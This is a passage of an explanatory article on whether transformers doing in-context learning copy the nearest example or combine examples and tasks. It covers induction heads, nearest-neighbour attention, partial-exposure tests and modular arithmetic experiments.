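# Do transformers trained on in-context tasks match the nearest example, or combine what they have seen?

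## What matching and combining mean, and how their predictions differ

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a task that it infers from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The usual demonstration takes a large language model and a few translation pairs:

maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

The model continues with "dog", although nothing in the line mentions French, English or translation. The two complete pairs are in-context examples, which are inputs given with their correct outputs. "Chien" is the query, the input whose output the model must predict. The task is the hidden rule that links inputs to outputs, here translation from French into English.

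*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats prompts like this as a narrow part of a wider ability, since language models also adapt to instructions, explanations and role play. Most research on the mechanism still uses input–output pairs, because they let researchers calculate the output each candidate mechanism would produce.

The correct answer, "dog", doesn't establish how the model produced it. A model that reused the output of the most similar example would presumably output "cat", so that simple form of matching doesn't explain the answer. But the model has surely seen French–English translation in its training text, and it may just have recognised a familiar task. This prompt can't show whether the model could have learned a task it had never seen.

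### Training on tasks that the researcher generates

Nobody can list every task in the training text of a large language model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), got around this by training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on generated numbers. Their main family of tasks was the linear functions of 20 variables. For each prompt they drew a random list of 20 weights $w$, drew random inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and computed each output as $f(x_i) = w^\top x_i$, that is, each input number times its weight, added up. The network received

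$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \ldots,\ x_k,\ f(x_k),\ x_{\text{query}}$$

and training pushed down its squared error in predicting each output from the pairs before it. After 500,000 training steps with 64 fresh prompts each, it had seen 32 million linear functions, every one of them known to the experimenters. They then froze the network and tested it on newly drawn weights.

The transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 in-context examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the textbook method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, reaches zero error at 20 examples, as soon as there are as many examples as unknowns.

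Most later experiments on the question use this design. It lets experimenters separate training tasks from held-out tasks, which they deliberately keep out of training.

### Two levels of matching and two of combining

A transformer trained on in-context tasks can draw on the examples in its prompt and on whatever its weights retain from its training tasks. Matching and combining can each apply to either source.

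*Example matching* stays inside the prompt: the network finds the in-context example most similar to the query and reuses its output, perhaps after a simple adjustment. *Task matching* reaches back to training. The network finds the training task that best fits the whole prompt and applies that. (In the Bayesian version of this account, the network weights every training task by how probable it makes the prompt.)

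*Combining examples* means computing an answer from several in-context examples when no single one determines it. *Recombining tasks* means solving a held-out task by combining components learned from different training tasks, such as by applying one learned function to the output of another.

A further explanation is that training produced a *general procedure*, a method that fits any task in a family from the prompt without reference to particular training tasks. Least squares is the standard candidate. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) compares it to an in-context learner, since both take a set of pairs and return a prediction for a new input. A general procedure will usually combine examples, but a network could also combine them using a trick that works only for a handful of trained tasks, whereas a general procedure works across the whole family.

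The phrase "composing training examples" is ambiguous. To most people in machine learning, a training example is something that changed the weights. But *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses "training data" for the labelled pairs in the prompt, reasonably, since those pairs play the role that a training set plays in ordinary statistics. So "the model composes its training examples" could mean that it solves for a rule from two pairs in the prompt, or that it combines two functions from its training, and a network might do either without the other.

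Another common pair of terms also doesn't fully separate matching from combining. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) distinguishes "task retrieval" (recalling patterns from training) from "task learning" (picking up new patterns at inference time). Task retrieval corresponds roughly to task matching, but task learning would cover both a network that copies the nearest example and one that runs least squares.

### The nearest-neighbour rule, and how attention computes it

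Example matching has an exact form in statistics, the nearest-neighbour rule. Given in-context examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N)$ and a query $x_q$, it predicts

$$\hat y = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert x_q - x_i \rVert .$$

In words: find the example at the smallest distance from the query and return its output. The soft version lets every example contribute, with closer ones counting for more:

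$$\hat y = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_q - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert x_q - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)} .$$

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast an example's influence falls off with distance. A large $\sigma$ gives a prediction close to the plain mean of all the outputs, and as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the nearest neighbour gets all the weight.

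Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input, has nearly the same form. The network scores each earlier position by a dot product with the current one, exponentiates the scores, divides by their total (this step is the softmax), and uses the results as weights in an average. To see the link, suppose all the vectors have length 1. Then $\lVert x_q - x_i\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x_q^\top x_i$, so

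$$\exp(-\lVert x_q - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\exp(x_q^\top x_i/\sigma^2).$$

The factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the same for every example, so it cancels in the division and leaves softmax attention. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives this derivation and identifies the bandwidth with the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores.

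Attention doesn't correspond exactly to the classical estimator, which measures similarity by geometric distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) stresses that attention learns its measure of similarity in training. A trained network can therefore ignore irrelevant features of the input and still be matching examples.

Training can find this solution for a single attention layer. Li and colleagues proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere with random labels of +1 and −1. Given a suitable starting point, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error) drives the layer's error on nearest-neighbour prediction to zero by making its attention ever sharper.

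Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, proved a limit on predicting by majority vote among the $K$ nearest examples. When $K$ is odd and at least 3, and at least two examples are left outside the vote, every one-layer transformer of the type they studied gets some prompts wrong if it must answer directly, even when the distances are clearly separated. The same layer succeeds if it can write out intermediate steps, selecting the nearest example, masking it, and moving on to the next. The proof covers only one layer, so it does not establish this limit for deeper networks.

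### One prompt and its possible answers

Suppose the rule is $y = 2a + 3b$. The prompt shows that (1,0) gives 2 and (0,1) gives 3, and the query is (1,1). Both examples are at distance 1 from the query, so the nearest-neighbour rule returns 2 or 3, depending on how it breaks the tie. The soft version gives each example half the weight and returns 2.5, whatever the bandwidth.

Combining uses both examples. The first fixes the coefficient of $a$ at 2 but leaves the coefficient of $b$ undetermined, and the second fixes the coefficient of $b$ at 3. Together they determine the linear rule, which gives 5 as the answer.

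If the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, the average $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ lies between the smallest and largest $y_i$, here between 2 and 3. No such weights could have brought it up to 5, however the network measures similarity. An accurate answer well outside the range of the shown outputs is therefore strong evidence against averaging.

It is not yet evidence for combining examples. Task matching can leave the range too, depending on what the network met in training:

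| Explanation | What happens with the prompt | Answer for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Example matching | Copies the output of one example | 2 or 3 |
| Soft example matching | Averages the two outputs | 2.5 |
| Task matching, trained on 2a + 4b and 5a + b | Applies 2a + 4b, the better fit | 6 |
| Task matching, trained on 2a + 3b among others | Applies 2a + 3b | 5 |
| Recombining tasks, trained on 2a and 3b separately | Adds the two known functions | 5 |
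| Combining examples by a general procedure | Solves for both coefficients by least squares | 5 |

The limit on range also comes from averaging, not from transformers in general. Some theoretical work studies linear attention, which drops the softmax, so the weights need not sum to 1. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) writes its prediction as $\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top M x_q$, where $M$ is a learned matrix. With $M$ set to the identity, the prediction in the example is 2·1 + 3·1 = 5. One step of gradient descent on the two examples, starting from zero coefficients with a step size of 1, gives the same prediction. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows in general how a linear attention layer can carry out such a step.

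The formula got the right answer partly by luck, though. If we replace the first example with "(2,0) gives 4", which obeys the same rule, the formula returns 4·2 + 3·1 = 11, while least squares still returns 5. Changing the examples while keeping the rule fixed is often a better way to tell two methods apart than checking whether a single answer is right.

### What counts as evidence

Success on held-out tasks is weaker evidence of combining than it seems, because example matching needs no stored tasks and so can work on new ones. Li and colleagues proved that their single layer, once trained, still behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule on prompts from a different distribution, provided that inputs stay on the sphere, outputs stay bounded, and examples with a different output are clearly further away than the nearest one. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence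 of the current item and copy what followed it, can also work on new tasks without stored ones. A held-out task may also be so close to a training task that applying the old one gives nearly the right answer.

Garg and colleagues calculated how well a network would do if it always found and applied the best of its 32 million training functions. The expected error is 0.216, but their network got below 0.001 with 40 examples. With only 10,000 training functions, the best one would give an expected error of 0.505, yet a network trained on that many came close to the accuracy of the original. So the network was not retrieving a single stored function. The calculation doesn't cover blends of several stored functions, which could come closer than any one of them.

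Patterns of error usually reveal more about a network's method than success rates do, provided the candidate methods disagree on the test prompts. In one test, Garg and colleagues gave all the in-context inputs the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query almost always had a different pattern. The query was therefore far from every example, which makes nearest-neighbour methods much less accurate. The network's error rose to 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, but stayed close to that of least squares.

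*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions when the prompt has too few examples to determine the answer. Suppose the only example maps (1,0) to 2, and the query is (0,1). Nearest neighbour returns 2. Least squares, which by convention picks the smallest coefficients that fit, gives the second coordinate a coefficient of zero and returns 0. In eight dimensions, the paper's transformer agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples, and much less well with nearest neighbours. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, and only networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

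This agreement has limits. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained transformers on one-variable functions $ax + b$ with $a$, $b$ and $x$ all between −5 and 5, so no training output could exceed 5·5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of $9x$, their largest network followed the line up to about 30 and then went flat, whereas least squares would have kept following the line. The plateau came from training, while an average of neighbours depends on the outputs in the prompt, so averaging doesn't explain it either. On functions much steeper than those in training, a 12-layer network had a mean squared error of 73.5, compared with 4.0 for averaging the three nearest neighbours.

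Naim and colleagues conclude that transformers do not perform linear regression on this task, which seems too strong. A network could approximate least squares over its training range and saturate beyond it, and this would produce the same plateau. The result does rule out a general procedure that works on inputs and outputs of any size.

When several explanations fit a transformer's behaviour, examining its internal activity can help distinguish them. Akyürek and colleagues used a probe, a small auxiliary network trained to predict a chosen quantity from that activity. It recovered the least-squares coefficients, mostly from the later layers. This shows that the information is present, but the transformer might not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing or deleting part of the internal activity and checking how the transformer's predictions change.

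In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) did this with networks trained on three frequent tasks and many rare ones. In their linear-regression networks, deleting the directions that encode the frequent tasks removed 84 per cent of the prompt's contribution to accuracy on those tasks, but did not reduce accuracy on tasks from outside the training set. Deleting a different, nearly perpendicular set of directions removed 85 per cent of the contribution on the outside tasks and 3 per cent on the frequent ones. The same network therefore used both task matching and something more general.

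*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division among four circuits in small transformers. Some circuits estimate statistics from the prompt alone, and they also work on processes outside the training set. Others recognise processes from training, and on those they reach the same accuracy with fewer examples.

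## Copying unfamiliar patterns: matching that works on new data

The best-understood matching circuit in transformers is the induction head. Suppose a model reads the nonsense string

K 3 Q 9 K

and has to predict the next token (tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually words, parts of words or symbols). An induction head makes 3 more likely, because 3 came after K last time. What K and 3 mean plays no part in this.

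Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the circuit as a pair of attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position that holds 3 now also holds a record that K came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, K, with these records. The record at 3 matches, so attention goes there.
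3. The head copies the token at that position, 3, towards the output.

One layer isn't enough. It could match the final K to the first K by comparing tokens, but it would then retrieve K instead of the token after it. Nothing at that next position shows that its token followed K until an earlier layer adds the record.

No step in the circuit depends on which tokens are involved, so the circuit also works on pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends and copies in this way on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help.

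### Training a small transformer to copy

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) observed this circuit forming in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They generated random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, with some tokens much more common than others. In each sequence, one segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. They trained the networks on new sequences at every step and measured how accurately the networks predicted the second copy of the segment.

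The out-of-distribution test used the same 64 tokens as training, but made them all equally common and changed the length of the repeated segment to 25 tokens.

A one-layer transformer had still not learned to copy after 20,000 training steps. Its predictions reproduced the overall token frequencies, whatever the sequence contained. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer began the same way. Its error fell on sequences like those in training, where guessing a common token helps, but not on the out-of-distribution sequences, where all tokens are equally common. At around step 2,000, both errors dropped abruptly.

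The two layers came into alignment at the same moment. To see what that means, let $x_s$ be the vector for an earlier token and $x_t$ the vector for the current one. The first layer writes $W_{OV}x_s$ into the position after the earlier token, and the second layer scores that position by

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}W_{OV}\,x_s .$$

If the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ is close to $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is about $\lambda\, x_t^\top x_s$, which is high when the two tokens are the same. The nearest-neighbour rule uses the same dot-product similarity, but the network applies it to the token *before* the one it will copy.

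Song and colleagues found that a strong diagonal appeared in this product just as the errors fell. They also measured the overlap between the ten main directions in which the first layer writes and the ten in which the second layer reads. Their measure was the largest singular value of $U^\top V$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ span the two sets of directions. This equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so it is 1 when they share a direction. The overlap jumped from roughly the level of a random network to nearly 1.

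The variety of the training data also mattered. In another experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. When the pool held fewer than about 740 segments, 20,000 training steps were not enough for the network to learn a copying rule that worked out of distribution. It memorised small pools instead, so it could do well on the training distribution without learning to copy.

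### Combining layers is not combining examples

The "composition" in the title of Song and colleagues' paper refers to combining layers. The first layer supplies the records and the second uses them, and neither can copy alone. But the answer still comes from one place in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is 2 → 4, 5 → 10, 7 →, and the rule is doubling. There is no earlier 7 to match. A version of the circuit that accepts approximate matches might match a similar number and return 4 or 10, but copying can't produce 14. Some networks adjust what they copy, but they still use a single example. For instance, some networks trained on modular arithmetic rescale one example's output by a ratio.

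So success out of distribution doesn't show that a network combined examples. An induction head works for any pair of tokens without relying on particular training sequences. That makes it a general procedure in a limited sense, but it can't produce an answer that no single example determines.

### The conjecture about fuzzy matching, and what happened to it

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues conjectured that induction heads in large models do more than repeat text. A "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of the circuit would match a token to a *similar* earlier one and output something similar to what followed it. In translation, for example, the head might match a French word to its English counterpart earlier in the prompt, then output the French equivalent of the next English word. The researchers suggested that such circuits could account for most in-context learning in large models.

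Olsson and colleagues' main evidence was the timing of changes during training. In a narrow window early on, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

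Olsson et al. (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This differs from performing a task from examples, and the difference mattered a lot. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both measures in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. If a researcher averages that output over prompts for one task and inserts the average into the model as it processes a prompt with scrambled example answers, the model becomes more likely to answer correctly.

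The two kinds of head are mostly distinct, but their scores are correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks given through examples no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, even when the top induction heads were spared. Removing induction heads had more effect on the measure that compares the 50th and 500th tokens, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

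Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, challenge this idea by training a model with 1 billion parameters while ignoring its errors wherever a repeated pair of tokens made the next token predictable by copying. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen positions ignored, scored 93.5 per cent, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the loss of copying.

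The model with weakened copying still learned from examples to do tasks such as naming a country's capital. Across 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples anyway. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the model with weakened copying scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model fell to 15.1, because part of its success had come from copying.

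These models have low absolute scores, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that in-context learning must develop from the sudden formation of induction heads.

The evidence for the fuzzy version of the conjecture is somewhat better than for the claim about "most" in-context learning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases rather than single tokens. These heads are responsible for word-level translation, so a looser kind of copying does serve at least one classic in-context task. Ordinary induction heads handle text that a model can only copy verbatim, such as nonsense strings. When the researchers disabled the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

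### When pretrained models depend on copying

Song and colleagues also removed induction heads from pretrained language models. In one task, the prompt gave 20 objects with their categories (sport, plant or animal) and the model had to categorise another object. Removing 50 induction heads barely affected accuracy when the prompt used the real category names. When arbitrary symbols replaced those names, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads.

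This makes sense if the ordinary version relies on knowledge in the weights. The weights can store the fact that a rose is a plant, but the model can learn which symbol stands for plants only from the prompt. It still doesn't have to combine examples, since it can use a learned measure of similarity to match the rose to one other plant and copy that plant's symbol.

The result is probably compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, though the two seem to conflict. Song and colleagues ablated induction heads even when they also carried task information, and their symbol task requires copying, which most natural-language tasks don't. On the ordinary version of the task, induction heads matter little in both studies.

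Copying can also be one step in a longer calculation. When Llama 2 70B solved school mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning, removing 250 induction heads cut its accuracy from 59 per cent to 1 per cent, while removing random heads left it at 50. The newer Llama 3 70B fell from 89 to 51 per cent, and its accuracy did not fall when only 100 induction heads were removed. Song and colleagues suggest that the models need to copy intermediate results into later steps. If so, the models would need induction heads even though they calculate the solution rather than copy it.

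They also tested the alignment between layers directly. Swapping the matching matrices $W_{QK}$ among induction heads barely changed how well models continued repeated sequences, whereas substituting matrices from random heads made them much worse at it. The induction heads seem to share a set of directions for passing on information about the previous token. Removing those directions, about a twentieth of the total in most models, sharply reduced copying accuracy, while keeping only those directions reduced it only slightly.

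### What the nearest-neighbour theorem assumes

Induction heads match identical or nearly identical tokens. For continuous inputs, Li and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention layer can learn the nearest-neighbour rule by gradient descent. What this implies about matching depends on the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that outputs average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. This means no rule links inputs to outputs, so combining examples gains nothing. The number of examples must also be large enough relative to the dimension. Li and colleagues simplify the layer by merging two of its weight matrices and freezing a third. They start every trainable weight at zero except one, which keeps the query from attending to itself. They also assume exact gradients, as if each step averaged over infinitely many prompts.

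Under these conditions, the whole training process reduces to two numbers, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{\xi_1 x_j^\top x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_1 x_j^\top x_q} + e^{\xi_1-\xi_2}} .$$

The number $\xi_1$ sets how sharply attention concentrates on close examples. The last term in the denominator is the query's attention to itself, and the query's output slot holds a zero. Li and colleagues prove that $\xi_1$ and the gap $\xi_2-\xi_1$ both grow without limit. The query's attention to itself therefore vanishes, and the nearest example ends up with all the weight.

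The special starting point may not matter much in practice. In simulations with random starting weights and ordinary training on small batches, the layer still converged to the nearest-neighbour rule, though more slowly with more examples or dimensions.

A more important limit is that the training target was the nearest neighbour's output. The theorem shows that gradient descent can train a transformer to match examples when matching gives the correct answer, but not that the transformer will prefer matching when the examples follow a rule.

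Matching also works on new inputs only if the learned measure of similarity can distinguish them. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, studied a similar layer trained on inputs from a fixed set of perpendicular directions, rather than from the whole sphere. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, the layer can't tell one test input from another, so it spreads its attention evenly and does no better than random guessing.

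Matching can fail even when the test inputs lie in the space that the training inputs span. Suppose the training inputs were only (1,0) and (0,1). Both have the same component along (1,1), so this component never helped to tell them apart, and by Deng and colleagues' formula the trained layer ignores it. Now suppose the test inputs are (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. When the query is (1,1)/√2, it lies entirely along the ignored direction, so the layer gives both kinds of example equal attention, even though one is identical to the query.

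### Similarity against a rule: the partial-exposure test

Cognitive psychologists have long asked whether people classify new things by their similarity to remembered examples or by a rule. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned this question into a test for machine learning, which they call partial exposure. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, adapted it to prompts. One of their items comes down to this:

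red triangle → hib, blue square → fep, red square → hib, blue triangle →

The blue triangle shares its shape with one example labelled "hib" and its colour with one labelled "fep", and it shares nothing with the red square. A model that matches on both features should split evenly between the two labels, while a model that looks for the simplest rule should answer "fep", because the two squares have different labels and so shape can't determine the label.

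No single example shows that colour is the feature that matters, so a model has to compare examples to find the rule. A consistent preference for "fep" would therefore be evidence of combining, unless the model favoured colour to begin with. The last step could still be a match, because once a model has used the examples to discount shape, it can copy the label of the blue square.

Dasgupta and colleagues first applied the test to networks that learned by changing their weights. One network, an older type than the transformer, classified film reviews as positive or negative. When no training review contained the word "film", it classified test reviews with the word at 84 per cent accuracy. The researchers then added training reviews that contained the word, all with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. The correct rule hadn't changed, but accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Image classifiers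 also tended, on average, to classify by similarity, though the strength of the tendency varied with the features.

Chan and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch always followed the rule when the examples were part of training and so stored in the weights. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the networks split evenly between the two labels, as they would if they were matching. The prompt also included a third label, to check that the networks weren't choosing at random.

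Before the prompt version of the test, the networks were trained on sequences in which the query always belonged to a class already shown in the prompt, so copying a label from that class was enough. Chan and colleagues point out that a rule would have worked equally well, and they read the result as a built-in bias towards similarity. If so, training can override it, because a network they trained on sequences that required the rule also applied it to new sequences.

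They then gave the test to pretrained language models, using colour and shape words with nonsense labels. A model might already prefer colour or shape, so they compared its answers with those on a control prompt without the third example. A model with 70 billion parameters leaned towards colour on the control prompt. But adding an example that singled out one feature made it choose by that feature more often, whether the feature was colour or shape. Its behaviour was therefore partly rule-based. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and practically absent at 1 billion.

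There seems to be no published replication of this test on newer language models, but related work addresses the difference between learning in the weights and learning from the prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on neighbouring pairs (A > B, B > C) inferred A > C, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that learning in the weights can go beyond similarity. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrained models can generalise more broadly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through further training. So the small transformers' reliance on similarity in the prompt doesn't extend to language models in general.

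*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests copying against doing the task more directly. In some prompts, all the examples have the same answer but the query has a different one. In others, the example answers follow a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, and the correct answer to the query breaks it. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model mostly continued the surface pattern, and its accuracy on letter counting stayed near zero throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model did the underlying task more often, but its performance could collapse suddenly from one stage of pretraining to another.

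## Modular arithmetic: from reusing one example to combining several

In arithmetic, an experimenter can work out exactly which queries a single example settles and which need at least two. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used this to find out whether transformers do more than reuse one example. Their tasks take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and return

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29,$$

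where "mod 29" means keeping only the remainder after division by 29, so that 65 becomes 7. The pair $(a,b)$ defines the task, and the network never sees it. A prompt is a row of number triples,

$$x_1\ y_1\ z_1\ \ \ x_2\ y_2\ z_2\ \ \ldots\ \ x\ y,$$

and the network must predict the missing $z$. Each sequence had room for 32 triples, so the last prediction could draw on 31 complete examples.

Both coefficients run from 0 to 28, so there are 29² = 841 possible tasks. There are also 841 possible inputs $(x,y)$. He and colleagues trained their networks on some of the tasks and some of the inputs, and kept the rest for testing.

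In modular arithmetic, unlike with ordinary linear functions, no held-out task is a near copy of a training task, because any two different tasks agree on exactly 29 of the 841 inputs. For example, $3x+5y$ and $3x+6y$ give the same output only when $y=0$. A network that applied a training task to a held-out one would be right 3.4 per cent of the time, the same as guessing at random among the 29 numbers. So a network that is accurate on a held-out task isn't just applying one of its training tasks.

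### Four phases

The trained networks fell into four phases, depending on how many tasks and what share of the inputs they had trained on. In the table, "out of distribution" means held-out tasks, and "yes" means an accuracy of at least 75 per cent.

| Phase | Training tasks, new inputs | Held-out tasks, familiar inputs | Held-out tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | no | no | no |
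| In-distribution generalisation | yes | no | no |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | yes | yes | no |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | yes | yes | yes |

The name of the third phase is a little misleading. The network can't have memorised the answers to a held-out task, because even familiar inputs never appeared in training with their outputs under that task. It has to get each answer from the prompt, but it can do this only for pairs of numbers it was trained on.

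Six-layer networks began to solve held-out tasks at 256 training tasks, about 30 per cent of the total. As they improved on held-out tasks, they got worse at their training tasks. He and colleagues see this as a change of method. A network with few training tasks can store them all and rely on task matching, but when there are too many to store, it has to work out the rule from the examples. Two-layer networks went straight from memorising to solving held-out tasks, and He and colleagues attribute this to their small capacity.

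The errors on held-out tasks fit this account. The loss used to measure them penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. In six-layer networks with few training tasks, this loss rose as the prompt gained examples, as one would expect if extra examples made a network more confident in the wrong stored task. With 512 training tasks, the loss fell steadily.

With 256 training tasks, the six-layer networks' accuracy on held-out tasks rose, then declined, and had faded by the end of the 200,000 training steps. He and colleagues suggest that memorising and generalising circuits compete, and that the memorising circuits eventually dominate at this number of tasks. Some four-layer networks declined in the same way, but more training tasks or more training inputs prevented this decline.

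The accuracy charts show the best of three runs with early stopping, which means using the network as it was before its performance declined. They therefore show what a network of a given size can reach at some point during training. Someone who tested only the finished six-layer network might have concluded that it had never learned anything beyond task matching.

The networks also needed carefully arranged training data to learn. He and colleagues chose the training tasks in sets of four, as the corners of a rectangle in the grid of all $(a,b)$ pairs. If (3,5) and (7,2) are in the training set, for example, so are (3,2) and (7,5). They reasoned that a task is easier to learn when the network has already learned one of its two coefficients. Every batch contained the same number of sequences from each task, with the same inputs in the same positions. Without these measures, the loss typically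 got stuck near 3.0, not much better than the 3.4 a network would get by giving all 29 numbers equal probability. Even with them, one four-layer network learned six of its 256 tasks almost instantly and needed far longer for the others.

So there is nothing special about the number 256. Networks needed more training tasks when the modulus was 37 or 47 rather than 29. (Transformers trained on linear regression show a threshold in the number of tasks too.)

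The threshold held up in a second study. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer networks on the same arithmetic, with four runs for each setting. The networks again became able to solve held-out tasks on familiar inputs at 256 training tasks. They solved held-out tasks on new inputs only at the highest task counts, and only when the researchers carefully tuned the share of training inputs.

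Qchohi and Rossi also found a sign of the transition that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. They produced many slightly different versions of a network's weights, all plausible given its training, and measured how much their predictions disagreed. The disagreement dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks. This measure helps detect when a network has changed, though it doesn't identify the method the network now uses.

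### Rescaling one example or adding several

He and colleagues propose that networks in the fourth phase use two algorithms. The first, *ratio matching*, looks for an example that is a multiple of the query. If some number $c$ satisfies

$$(x,y) = c\,(x_i,y_i) \bmod 29,$$

the network returns $c\,z_i \bmod 29$. This works whenever the query and the example have the same ratio $y/x$. It is a form of example matching, with rescaling as the adjustment.

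The second, *modular regression*, writes the query as a weighted sum of several examples:

$$(x,y) = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i,y_i) \bmod 29, \qquad \hat z = \sum_i c_i\, z_i \bmod 29.$$

Suppose the hidden task is $a=3$, $b=5$, and the prompt contains two examples:

(1,2) → 13 and (2,1) → 11

The query (2,4) is twice the first example's input, so ratio matching doubles that example's output, 13, and returns 26. This is correct, since 3·2 + 5·4 = 26.

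The query (3,3) isn't a multiple of either example's input, so ratio matching doesn't apply. But (3,3) is the sum of the two inputs, so modular regression adds the outputs and returns 13 + 11 = 24, which is also correct.

The weights are rarely this simple. For the query (4,1), they are 9 and 12:

- 9·1 + 12·2 = 33, which leaves 4
- 9·2 + 12·1 = 30, which leaves 1
- 9·13 + 12·11 = 249, which leaves 17

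The rule gives the same answer: 3·4 + 5·1 = 17.

Ratio matching is also less obvious than the doubling example suggests. The query (20,11) is 20 times (1,2), because 20·2 = 40, which is 11 modulo 29. The two inputs are far apart by ordinary distance, so a nearest-neighbour rule on the raw numbers would not help. The network has to learn a similarity measure that treats (20,11) and (1,2) as alike.

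### How many queries one example can settle

An input other than (0,0) has 28 non-zero multiples, counting itself. If two inputs have different ratios, their sets of multiples don't overlap. So when the examples in a prompt have $k$ different ratios, ratio matching can answer $28k$ queries, plus (0,0), whose output is always 0:

$$1 + 28k \ \text{ of } \ 841.$$

Inputs can have 30 ratios, the 29 values of $y/x$ and one more for inputs with $x=0$. Ratio matching therefore needs an example of each ratio before it can answer every input.

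Modular regression needs only two examples, provided that neither input is a multiple of the other. The equations for $c_1$ and $c_2$ then have exactly one solution for every query. This condition, $x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 \neq 0 \bmod 29$, holds for two randomly chosen non-zero inputs with probability 29/30.

Random examples sometimes repeat a ratio, which slows ratio matching down further. The averages for random non-zero inputs are:

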